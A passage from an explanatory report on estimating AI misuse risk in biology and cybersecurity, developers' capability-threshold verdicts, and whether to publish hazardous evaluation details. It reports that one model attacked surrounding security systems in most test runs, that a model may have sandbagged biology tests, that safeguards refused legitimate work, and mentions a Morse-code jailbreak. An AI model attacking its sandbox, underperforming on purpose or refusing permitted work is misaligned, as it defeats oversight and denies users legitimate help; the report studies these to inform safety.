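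If his figures for intent were ten times too low for every group, the chance of an epidemic without AI would be about 1.5% a year, which is higher than his estimate with AI. The estimated increase from AI would still be about sevenfold, because the error would multiply both estimates equally. Risk models of this kind are therefore more reliable for comparing risk with and without AI than for estimating the absolute risk.

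Even the comparison depends partly on judgements about motive. Someone who expects a 20% chance of success after three months' work is more likely to try than someone who expects a 1% chance after a year. Righetti therefore doubles the rate of attempts in his AI scenario for everyone except people with doctorates in laboratory biology. Under his central values, the expected number of capable attempts rises almost eightfold with this adjustment and less than fivefold without it.

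Access to materials and the strength of defences can change the estimated harm nearly as much as a model's skill can. In the 2025 study by Williams and colleagues, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. When the experts assumed that AI companies had strong protection against jailbreaks and that the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%, reversing almost nine-tenths of the increase from the 0.3% starting point.

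The nine cyber risk models leave these protections out. They assume that attackers have full use of the AI model and that defenders don't respond, partly because attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a term for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. If one attacker in ten could do so, the added harm could fall by less than nine-tenths, because those who got through would probably be more skilled than the rest.

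### Why twice the score need not mean twice the harm

A model that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as dangerous. Yu and colleagues warn against assuming this, giving the example of toxic language, where halving a model's score does not necessarily halve the harm. Harm would be proportional to a score only if each extra point made the same difference to an attack, regardless of who was using the model or where the scale began.

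In the malware study, some points clearly made more difference than others. For one group, the estimate started at 25% and rose to only 28% or 29% for a model that could solve only the 7-minute puzzle. It more than doubled for a model that could solve the four-hour puzzle. A benchmark that awards one point per puzzle would count both puzzles equally.

A step that already succeeds most of the time has little room to improve, however high the model scores. The forecasters in the later survey also expected risk to rise proportionally less than success in the laboratory. They put the risk of an outbreak at 0.3% if 5% of novices with a model completed the main laboratory tasks and at 1.3% if half of them did, so a tenfold increase in success raised the forecast just over fourfold.

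How people use a model matters too. To allow for this, Yu and colleagues suggest calibrating benchmark results, by which they mean weighting them by how common each kind of request is in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. It was therefore about seven times as likely to answer the second kind. But the second kind was also far more common in a collection of real conversations, at 5.93% of requests compared with 0.05%. The formula gives about 11 unrefused self-harm requests per million and about 9,000 unrefused sexual ones, a difference of roughly 800 times. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

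This kind of calibration suits harms that build up over many ordinary conversations. It is less useful for weapons, because requests for help with them are rare and one determined person can keep trying until the model answers. It also doesn't account for how severe each harm would be.

A few severe attacks can account for most of the total harm. Suppose 99 cyberattacks cost $1 million each and one costs $1 billion, for a total of $1.099 billion. A model that doubled the number of ordinary attacks would add $99 million, or 9%, while one that doubled only the disasters would add $1 billion, or 91%, even though it would add only one attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find such extremes hard to estimate, and recommend modelling them separately.

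### The charge of false precision

One objection to all these estimates is that multiplying several guesses just produces another guess, but one that looks more precise. In 2024 Peppin and colleagues described research on AI and biological risk as "nascent, often speculative in nature", and a formula can't improve the evidence that goes into it. Righetti himself notes that experts have used similar risk models of nuclear terrorism and reached very different conclusions. People can also mistake a number like 1.5% for a measurement once it is repeated without its range.

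Murray and colleagues reply that vague words are worse. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase the damage from cyberattacks would fit almost any outcome. If an analyst predicts a tenfold increase and losses stay flat, everyone can see that an assumption was wrong and look for it. Separate estimates also show where people disagree, as they did in the malware study.

This reply works better for cybercrime than for epidemics. Criminals attack companies constantly, so a wrong forecast should show up in a few years' losses, although new defences and poor records would complicate the comparison. An epidemic forecast could be wrong for decades without anyone being able to tell. The chance of ten years without an epidemic would be 97% if the true risk were 0.3% a year and 86% if it were 1.5%, so a decade without one would barely help anyone choose between the two estimates.

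Researchers can instead test some of the individual steps, and the results so far give reason for caution about expert judgement. Before the laboratory trial reported, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 17 virologists what percentage of novices with a model would complete the main tasks. Their median answer was 40%, compared with 16% from the skilled forecasters and an actual result of 5.2%. The groups were small, so the gap between the virologists and the forecasters could be due to chance, but specialists who know laboratory work well may not know how beginners do at it.

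The reply also depends on analysts publishing their assumptions. Righetti put his risk model online so that readers can enter their own estimates and see how the final number changes.

A wide range of estimated harm can still be enough for a decision. Suppose a risk model estimates that an AI model would add between $200 million and $20 billion of harm a year, and a safeguard would halve that harm. If the safeguard costs $50 million a year, it is worth having even at the bottom of the range, where it prevents $100 million of harm. If it costs $1 billion a year, the decision depends on where in the range the true harm lies, and the developer can look for the assumption that most affects the estimate.

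## Deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold

Developers usually have to decide how to guard a model before anyone has a reliable estimate of the harm it could do, so they set capability thresholds in advance and check whether each new model has reached them. The Frontier Model Forum describes these thresholds as abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. Some developers list the safeguards that each threshold requires. Others add safeguards first and then assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

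OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the High level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical, the top level, in cybersecurity:

- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention;
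- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when given only a broad goal.

Neither definition mentions a benchmark score, so someone has to judge which results would show that a model meets it.

### Below, above or unable to rule it out

Suppose the threshold is the ability to guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work. A model that can't solve simple yeast problems, even with good elicitation, is probably below it. A model that greatly increased the number of novices who completed the work in a trial would be above it. If a model answers every yeast question correctly but nobody has run a trial, the developer can say only that the model might have the ability.

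The yeast questions are a rule-out test, while the trial is a rule-in test because success in it is evidence that the model has the dangerous ability. Rule-out tests are usually much cheaper, but the leading models now do well on most of them. The Frontier Model Forum says that if a model seems able to remove the known bottlenecks, its developer may add precautionary safeguards or run a fuller simulation of the threat. Adding safeguards is often quicker than waiting months for a trial, and it avoids the danger of releasing an unprotected model in the meantime.

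The wording of a verdict can show how firm it is. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company is "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but that none of them reaches the High threshold in AI self-improvement.

### How much a test result should change the verdict

A hypothetical example shows why a good rule-out test is useful and how it can stop working. Suppose 10% of models like the one being tested are over the danger threshold. The test flags 90% of the models over the threshold and 20% of those under it, and clears the rest.

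Of 1,000 such models, 100 are over the threshold and 900 are under it. The test flags 90 of the 100 and 180 of the 900, or 270 in total. A flagged model therefore has a 33% chance (90 in 270) of being over the threshold. Of the 730 models the test clears, 10 (1.4%) are over the threshold.

Two-thirds of the flags are false alarms, so a flag is a reason to investigate further. A negative result is much more decisive, because it lowers the chance that the model has crossed the threshold from 10% to 1.4%.

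Now suppose the testers use poor tools and allow too little time, so that every model looks weaker than it is. The test flags only 30% of models that are over the line and 5% of those that are under it. A flagged model now has a 40% chance of being over the line, slightly higher than before. But the test clears 70 dangerous models along with 855 others, so a cleared model still has a 7.6% chance of being over the line, and the testers have learned very little from clearing it. A second test with the same poor tools wouldn't help much either, because it would probably miss the skill for the same reason.

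A clear result can also become less reassuring when the test stays the same. If the previous model was already close to the line, experts might put the chance that its successor is over it at 50% before any testing:

| Situation | Chance over the line if flagged | Chance over the line if cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 10% beforehand, good elicitation | 33% | 1.4% |
| 10% beforehand, poor elicitation | 40% | 7.6% |
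| 50% beforehand, good elicitation | 82% | 11% |

Developers of the leading models are closer to the last row than they were a few years ago. A result that would once have been enough for them to call a model safe may now leave too much risk.

### Biology in 2025: High without definitive evidence

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it placed the model below its High capability threshold, although it said that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, one was nearly saturated, and o3 matched or outperformed human experts on the other three.

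That July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, and later in the summer it did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5. In the GPT-5 system card, it again stated that it had no definitive evidence that the model met its definition of High. It called the decision precautionary, and no single test result determined it. The new models may have been more capable than o3, but OpenAI had also changed how it handled doubt. By the summer, it no longer required proof that a model with strong scores had crossed the threshold, as it had in April, and instead applied High safeguards because nothing proved that the model was below it.

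A precautionary rating may be easier to reverse than one based on direct evidence. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025, although employees kept finding problematic answers. Some users reportedly received step-by-step guides that employees thought high-school biology students could follow. It is unclear which rating the newspaper meant. The rating in the published GPT-5 card is High, and OpenAI has kept its later flagship models at that level.

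OpenAI took a similar approach to cyberattacks. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said in December that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. The following February it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

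### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert opinion and a few days of preliminary tests. It published no scores with the announcement, so outsiders could not check the decision.

In response to the verdict, OpenAI immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework requires.

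OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, firmly concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, which had previously been in doubt. It describes three kinds of evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the flaws before, so it built a version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On this version, Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing much less text. Finally, experts set Astra to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

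The experts' tests matter most because they come closest to the definition. They are rule-in tests, in which the model itself did the dangerous thing. A perfect benchmark score on known flaws could not have shown that the model could find new ones in a well-protected system.

Applying the definition still required some judgement. It refers to "many" critical systems, but the expert tests OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI did not say which of the two conditions Astra had met. The definition also rules out any human intervention, while OpenAI's plain-language summary refers more loosely to attacks "without a person guiding each step". In the browser test, the experts had to point the model to a better-protected copy after its first success. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which is another reason for doubt. AISI's Zero Energy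 results three months later support OpenAI's verdict, although that network was simulated and had no security team.

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September even though it had reached Critical, because the company judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. That decision was separate from deciding whether Astra had crossed the threshold, and it relied on different evidence. On OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, for example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The filters and monitoring around the model have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

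OpenAI also had to consider what the model might do without a malicious user. It built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of runs and Astra in none. A capability threshold doesn't measure this behavior, because equally skilled models may differ greatly in how often they use their skills without permission.

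OpenAI can withhold a model even if it hasn't crossed a new threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company withheld because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

### GPT-6.2 and the next line in biology

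In November 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology and chemistry, according to the system card passages that thezvi quotes. It was also the first model OpenAI had released that met the High threshold in AI self-improvement, which the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not meet.

For biology, "meets" is a stronger claim than July's "treating as". The definition of High concerns what a novice could do, and no published laboratory trial has yet tested that directly with a 2026 model.

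It was harder to decide whether GPT-6.2 Astra had reached Critical in biology, and the evidence was mixed. OpenAI's tests for that level showed a small overall improvement. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, while SecureBio found no distinct step change. Two experts in pandemic science found the model weak at coming up with new biological threats.

Turner quotes OpenAI's description of the exercise, in which the experts used a version of the model without safeguards but had to keep their prompts minimal and open-ended. They were imitating the early stages of an attack by someone without specialised knowledge. The model's failure is good evidence about that kind of user, but much weaker evidence about a specialist who spends weeks trying to get the best results from the model.

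thezvi doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating in biology but isn't confident that it doesn't. He thinks the mixed results fit a model that sensed it was being tested and was less inclined to do well, whether deliberately or not. If so, the effect would be the same as poor elicitation, and the low scores would rule out very little. Small falls in scores can also be due to chance, and the overall results don't settle which explanation is right. OpenAI has begun preparing for a model that crosses the line, with four detailed scenarios to guide its threat modelling and safeguards.

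### Do developers' reports support their verdicts?

Critics said in 2025 that developers' evaluation reports mostly failed to support their safety claims. Their main complaint was that companies published strong scores and declared the model below the danger threshold without explaining how the scores led to that conclusion. For example, in its assessment of o3, OpenAI said its models did not do well enough on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges to be dangerous in cybersecurity, but its Deep Research system solved 70% of them. OpenAI did not say what score would have been high enough.

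Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently or completely help people through the main bottlenecks in making weapons. It published the model's results on six multiple-choice tests but did not compare them with human scores. The model's low scores on cyber tests better supported the company's conclusion about cyber capabilities, though the company did not specify what result would have led to a different conclusion.

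Anthropic could not rule out dangerous biological capability in Claude Opus 4 but judged Claude Sonnet 4 to be below the danger threshold, partly because Sonnet was less capable. That comparison would be reassuring only if Opus were known to be safe. Anthropic had also said, when discussing an earlier model, that LAB-Bench was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In its report on the Claude 4 models, it reported their LAB-Bench results as below the threshold and did not mention the earlier statement.

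Poor elicitation made these verdicts weaker still, as the later reruns with better methods showed.

OpenAI's 2026 reports address part of this criticism. They give indicative thresholds for the High biology tests and show how refusals affect the scores. Infobae reported that GPT-Rosalind-6 passed three of the four thresholds after the adjustment for refusals, and that OpenAI kept the model's High rating on that basis. The GPT-6.2 card separates the tests for High and Critical from those that are only informational, so readers can see which results are meant to affect the rating. For Astra's cyber rating, OpenAI described attacks the model had carried out.

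The weakest part is still the connection between a score and the definition of a threshold. OpenAI cautions that its biology tests measure specific skills and don't fully examine a model's ability to cause harm. Whether a model passes two or three of four written tests doesn't establish whether a novice could cause severe harm with its help.

In February 2026, thezvi raised similar doubts about Anthropic in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He agreed with the company's decision to release that model under its ASL-3 protections, the stronger set it had introduced with Opus 4, but he thought the process behind the decision was breaking down and might not give the right answer for the next major model. Anthropic acknowledged that weak elicitation had reduced its confidence in the result of one test of whether the model could hide harmful actions. He would be sceptical of any failure on such a test, because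 a deceptive model would have a reason to fail.

The critics had also doubted that test results would affect companies' decisions much. The delay to Astra is evidence against that, since OpenAI paused work within a day of its verdict. But the Hugging Face attack three weeks earlier had also put pressure on the company, so it is hard to know whether the tests alone would have led to the pause.

### Which mistake is worse?

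Some critics think precautionary verdicts rely on tests that overstate the danger. Benchmark tasks are short and self-contained, whereas a real weapons project takes months and requires someone to learn from failures. These critics therefore think developers are right to set high thresholds, because a model can outscore experts on a test and still be of limited use to an attacker. Peppin and colleagues similarly object that better plans may not lead to completed attacks.

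The safeguards also burden legitimate users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop ordinary work, including defensive cybersecurity and tasks with no obvious connection to security. Organisations that want GPT-Rosalind-6 must show that they have a legitimate scientific mission, a credible use for it and control over who has access. Small laboratories may find this hard.

Safeguards can also block the wrong requests. Researchers tested 16 combinations of models and agent software on 61 legitimate biology tasks and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused legitimate tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. Filters that acted before the model began to reason caused most of the refusals, so better safeguards could reduce refusals of legitimate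 work without changing the threshold.

The opposing argument is that waiting for proof of harm takes too long. An epidemic can't be reversed, and a laboratory trial can take longer than the time between two model releases. A developer can relax a safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary, but can't take back help that an attacker has already received. The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, so even a perfect release decision would have come too late to prevent it.

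The two sides could accept the same test results and still disagree, because they differ on how bad each mistake would be. If missing a dangerous model would be 50 times as bad as putting safeguards on a safe one, safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above about 2% (1 in 51). If it would be only four times as bad, the chance has to be above 20% (1 in 5). In the invented example, both sides would put safeguards on a flagged model, which has a 33% chance of being over the threshold, and neither would put them on a model that a well-run test had cleared. They would disagree about a model that a badly run test had cleared, which has a 7.6% chance of being over the threshold. Better elicitation could resolve that disagreement without either side changing its view of how bad each mistake would be.

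Another drawback of precaution is that if every leading model receives the same rating, the rating no longer distinguishes between them. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are both rated Critical in cybersecurity, although the newer model took about a third of the time to complete AISI's hardest range. thezvi suggests that OpenAI may need a higher level to test for. Otherwise, a model could become far more dangerous without crossing another threshold that requires stronger protections.

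## What publishing can harm and what withholding costs

Outsiders can check a developer's verdict only if they can see the evidence behind it, but some of that evidence could help an attacker. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

Bostrom distinguishes these hazards partly by what spreads. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, and sometimes merely from proof that something is possible. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to a dangerous possibility, even if the information was already public. An attacker has to search through countless ways to do harm for one that works, and defenders shorten that search when they discuss their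 worst weaknesses in public.

One evaluation can create data, idea and attention hazards. Suppose a team reports that a model can guide novices through a difficult laboratory procedure. The model's instructions would be a data hazard. The news that novices can now do the procedure would be an idea hazard if it reached people who had thought this impossible, and an attention hazard if it reached people who could have found out but had never considered it.

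Hiding information can attract attention too. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a book he found rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An evaluator who publishes a model's results on nine topics and conspicuously withholds the tenth may draw attention to the tenth in the same way.

### What each part of an evaluation gives away

| Part | What an attacker could gain | Who needs it to check the result |
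|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Solutions that specialists have already checked | Researchers looking for wrong answers and shortcuts |
| Threat model | A list of the steps, with the hardest ones marked | Experts judging whether the test covers the right obstacle |
| Elicitation method | A way to get more out of the model or past its refusals | Evaluators judging whether a low score means a weak model |
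| Transcripts (records of the model's work) | Dangerous answers, and the prompts that produced them | Evaluators looking for cheating, refusals and grading errors |
| Score by topic | Which model to use for which task | Developers, governments and others deciding what to protect |
| Overall score | A sign that a model is worth trying | Anyone who relies on the verdict |

Evaluators can often publish a small sample of their material without revealing the rest. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) recommends that a benchmark report include one sample question, with hazardous details such as the name of the virus removed. A sample would show readers the answer format, but not how many questions contain clues to their own answers. O'Brien and colleagues needed all of WMDP to count those.

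The Frontier Model Forum would share full threat models only with trusted experts, and would keep those for the most severe threats mostly private. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also wanted to reserve detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies, while sharing general insights widely. They suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to others than its exact numbers, which may be more sensitive. How sensitive the structure is depends on what it contains. Righetti's six terms reveal nothing about how to make a virus, but the ordered task list that Ackerman and colleagues restricted would reveal much more.

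Elicitation methods are harder to divide into what is safe to publish and what is not. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. It also mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when people asked in Morse code. Anyone who reads about that method can use it. Many of the experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but the experts didn't agree enough for the Forum to recommend this. The Forum suggests publishing the hours spent on elicitation and general principles, such as whether the model had tools. Even that would help readers tell whether a low score followed an afternoon's effort or a month's.

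Transcripts reveal the most, because they can contain the questions, the elicitation method and the dangerous answers. Evaluators also find mistakes in them that don't show up in a score. OpenAI read transcripts and discovered that models had worked out a hidden rule of its protein test, and SecureBio and RAND found the bad advice about DNA assembly in the laboratory participants' conversations. A public report could give the number of refusals and suspected cheating attempts, while a few outside reviewers read the transcripts in confidence.

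An overall score helps an attacker least, but it can mislead everyone else. *STREAM (ChemBio)* criticises reports that give results only with safeguards on, because the model then looks less dangerous than it may be once someone finds a jailbreak. Bostrom notes that when the danger comes from partial information, the best response may be to provide more. Here that would mean also publishing the score measured without safeguards, even though it is more alarming.

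### Why a score by topic is sensitive

The industry consortium MLCommons had to decide how much detail to publish about which systems are easiest to jailbreak. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives each system an overall grade but withholds each system's results by hazard and by type of attack. It reports results for each hazard category only as a combined figure for all systems.

An invented example shows what this hides. Two models face equal numbers of jailbreak attempts on four topics, and the table gives the share each one blocks:

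| | Topics 1 to 3 | Topic 4 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 60% | 90% |
| Model B | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Both combined | 92.5% | 72.5% | 87.5% |

An attacker interested in topic 4 who saw only the overall and combined figures would probably choose model B, because its grade is lower, and would get through 15% of the time. With the full table, the attacker would choose model A and get through 40% of the time. But a regulator without the full table would also think model A was safer, and wouldn't know to ask about topic 4.

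MLCommons treated every decision to publish as irreversible, because nobody can recall a published result. It also judged each item by the worst harm that could realistically follow, not the typical harm. It still expects to make an exception in future releases for each system's results on child sexual exploitation, because child-safety experts advised that these would be valuable to organisations that respond to it. MLCommons will publish results by category only if they include margins of error, since a wrong ranking could lead those organisations to pursue the wrong system.

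The exception suggests asking whether anyone besides the developer could act on the detail. A developer can fix its own model's weakness after a private warning, so publication adds little protection unless others also need to respond.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from 10 developers. It separates questions that models should refuse to answer for anyone, questions they should answer only for verified researchers, and harmless questions. Scores on these groups show how cautious models are without showing which biological threat each would help with. However, SecureBio also compares models by name on its capability tests, so readers can already see which one scores highest on practical virology. Some outside evaluators publish much less. Ho and Berg mention two sets of results that didn't name the models, which gives attackers very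 little but makes it impossible to hold a particular developer to account.

### The case for openness

Publishing a test lets other people repeat and correct it. Several developers already share details with selected organisations such as national AI safety institutes, but *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* argues that detailed public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

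Openness also makes developers more accountable. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside evaluators who see a company's internal tests can better interpret their own findings and verify its safety claims. This access also means more work for the company and a greater risk of leaks, and the public may still learn very little. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers an arrangement in which evaluators announce only that a review took place, who the developer was, and the review's purpose and dates. The announcement would be the same whether or not they had found something alarming, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed it.

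Evaluators can warn a government without publishing anything, as OpenAI did when it previewed GPT-5.6 for the US government. But other governments, DNA manufacturers and rival developers may also need the warning, and a private channel may not reach them. Secrecy also gives power to the people who control it. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that insiders gain status from access to secrets and so, unsurprisingly, see publication as a threat to national security.

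In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano, who helped start the evaluation group now called METR, argues that sharing such information reduces risk on balance. His two main reasons are that developers who underestimate a model are likely to guard it too weakly, and that governments respond largely to evidence of dangerous capabilities. He thinks a better and broader understanding of models could reduce the risk from AI by tens of per cent.

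The main downside he considers is faster AI progress, because impressive results attract investment and show researchers what to improve. He expects this downside to be fairly small, since the people building models already know them well and published results mostly inform everyone else. His "wild guess" is that the benefits are 5 to 10 times as large as the downside.

In the comments on Christiano's post, one reader worried that laboratories would compete for the best score on a test of dangerous capabilities, and proposed publishing only the highest score any model achieved on each task. This would also make it harder for an attacker to choose a model. METR's predecessor had done something similar by reporting how many AI agents completed each task. Another reader feared that an evaluation might reveal a much better way to use models, which is a stronger reason to withhold elicitation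 methods than to withhold scores. A third pointed out that secrecy can hurt safety researchers, who may be surprised by developments that other researchers are discussing freely.

The main limit of Christiano's argument for these benchmarks is that he was writing mostly about AI systems taking control, not about people misusing them. His estimate weighs the benefits of publishing against the harm of faster AI progress and doesn't count help to attackers. His point that outsiders learn the most from published results could be a reason not to publish when the risk is misuse, because a would-be attacker may be one of those outsiders. His ratio of 5 to 10 therefore can't settle whether to publish a virology result.

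### The case for withholding

Publication can't be undone, so caution makes sense whenever the people who need to act already know about the danger. The case for caution is weaker when they don't know, because the harm from a late warning may also be irreversible.

Evaluators may also fail to recognise a hazard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that information and attention hazards could arise in areas it does not flag. A detail that seems harmless to a computer scientist might solve a problem for someone with laboratory experience.

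Secrecy also protects the test, partly by keeping its questions out of training data. SecureBio withholds the solutions to its private tests even from the developers whose models it assesses. It gives them overall statistics so that they can't identify particular tasks and optimise for them. Sharing detailed scores could therefore weaken a test even if it didn't help an attacker.

When a developer keeps a test secret, readers can't tell whether the test is dangerous to publish or just poor. Ho and Berg had to take many of the developers' results on trust. They doubt that information hazards fully explain the secrecy, because developers also left out details that seem harmless, such as the range of possible scores, how they elicited the model's performance, and who tried to provoke dangerous answers. Developers also have a reason to test or report too little, since an alarming result brings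 extra safety work.

Ho and Berg accept that developers face difficult trade-offs, and legal risk is another reason for silence. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* says that without legal protection, organisations may have strong reasons to suppress information that would help everyone understand the risk. This explains why they stay silent but is a weaker justification for it, because the results most likely to create legal trouble are often the ones other people most need to know.

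The claim that any detail might be hazardous doesn't justify the least detailed reports. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the leading developers, recommends publishing how evaluators calculated their results, what expertise any participants had, and the study's limitations. Unlike an answer key, which could help an attacker a great deal, the fact that a score can exceed 100% is of no use to one.

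How much secrecy is reasonable also depends on the test result. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The developer then has less sensitive information to protect, and readers need the details to judge whether the test could have missed the ability. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This approach is sensible, but the public learns least about the most dangerous models, and a developer who wrongly clears a model may publish material that is more hazardous than it looks.

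### How Zhang and colleagues decided to publish

Zhang and colleagues faced this choice when they found that novices with AI models could outscore experts on some biology tests. They described the finding as a potential "barrier-lowering" attention hazard, because people with little training could learn from it that their lack of expertise might no longer stop them. They published it anyway, under a principle they call "informed openness". The sources they cite for this principle are a US advisory board's proposed framework for overseeing biological research and a UNESCO guide to AI in education.

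The researchers argue that concealing the evidence would hide a fast-changing risk and make it harder to develop rules, training and access controls. Publishing it would give people time to design safeguards before such capabilities became ubiquitous. To limit the harm, they left out operational detail and reported aggregated results.

The researchers were fairly open about scores but much less open about content. They named models and gave the novices' results for each benchmark. But because participants could use several models at once, those results don't show which model helped with which question. Participants agreed not to share the benchmark questions outside the study.

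The general idea was hardly new by February 2026, since SecureBio had reported the previous year that o3 outperformed most virologists. The study added that novices could get much of this help and that safeguards seemed to be only a minor obstacle. An attacker might find the result about safeguards encouraging, but developers needed to know it. The study also linked deferring to the models with doing better, which a malicious reader could take as advice. That advice is very general, but it makes the claim to have left out all instructional detail slightly too strong.

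On balance, the decision looks right. The main models in the study ran on their developers' computers, so the developers could strengthen any failing safeguards or withdraw the models, and the published result put pressure on them to do so.

### Would the same reasoning hold for an open-weight model?

Suppose the study had instead found that one open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, gave novices most of this help. The developer could release a safer version, but couldn't recall the existing copies or stop their owners from removing the safeguards.

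Some of Zhang and colleagues' reasoning would still hold. A warning could lead other developers to test their models more carefully before releasing the weights, and could help governments and DNA manufacturers prepare. But it would come too late for anyone to add safeguards before the capability spread.

The usual compromises also work less well for open-weight models. The Frontier Model Forum suggests keeping a specific vulnerability private until the developer has fixed it, or for a set time such as 12 months. A fix would not reach copies people had already downloaded. A year's delay would give others time to improve their defences, but the model would be just as helpful to an attacker afterwards. The Forum would also allow evaluators to name a model that is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help reduce the risk. With an open-weight model, those experts would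 have to work mostly on defences outside the model.

Publishing the model's name would be most useful to novices, who are least able to find the right model themselves. One argument for naming it anyway is that attackers can download it and test it themselves. A skilled group could do this, but a novice would struggle to judge the answers, as the overconfidence of the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues suggests. If 2 of 20 open-weight models were good enough to help, a novice who chose at random would have a 1 in 10 chance of picking one, and a published name would remove the guesswork.

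The reasoning of Zhang and colleagues would therefore support publishing the general finding that freely available models can now give novices this much help, but not the model's name alongside its scores by topic. Evaluators could share those privately with the developer, governments and the companies that host the weights. The drawback is that other people might keep building products on the model without knowing about the problem. If public benchmarks already made it obvious which model was meant, withholding the name would protect very little, so the evaluators might as well publish it.

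## Reporting results: who is told what

An evaluator who decides to warn a government about a model, but not the public, still has to decide what to put in each version of the report. Developers, outside evaluators and governments have all proposed rules for these reports, and some reporting duties are now law. They agree that public reports should leave out hazardous details, but disagree about who else should see those details and how much a public report must contain.

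### Three audiences for biology results

The Frontier Model Forum sorts the contents of a biology evaluation into three tiers, each with its own audience. Items marked with an asterisk may move to another tier depending on the result.

| Audience | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question, field of biology, general method, participants' background, models tested*, example tasks*, method of analysis*, main findings*, limitations, and the full methods and results for any public benchmark |
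| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers, other developers and key vendors | Full threat models*, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results*, and how testers enhanced the model* |
| Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the model's developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific weaknesses of a model*, the training data used to improve its biology scores, and private test sets |

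The main findings include the model's accuracy and its overall risk level with and without safeguards. If testers find a way to exploit a model, only people who need the model's name and the method to make a decision should learn them. The wider trusted network can learn that some model has such a weakness.

The Forum's default is to share information with a wider audience only when evaluators are highly confident that it won't create a hazard. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* starts from the opposite default of publishing as much as possible. Evaluators then practise "selective disclosure" by holding back three kinds of material: test sets with dangerous content, lessons from trying to break a model's safeguards, and questions that might leak into training data. Instead of publishing a dangerous test set, they can describe how they built and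 checked it, and perhaps write some harmless examples.

The two defaults matter most for material that nobody has classified. An evaluator following the Forum would withhold it until someone had shown it was safe, while one following the Canadian advice would publish it unless someone saw a danger.

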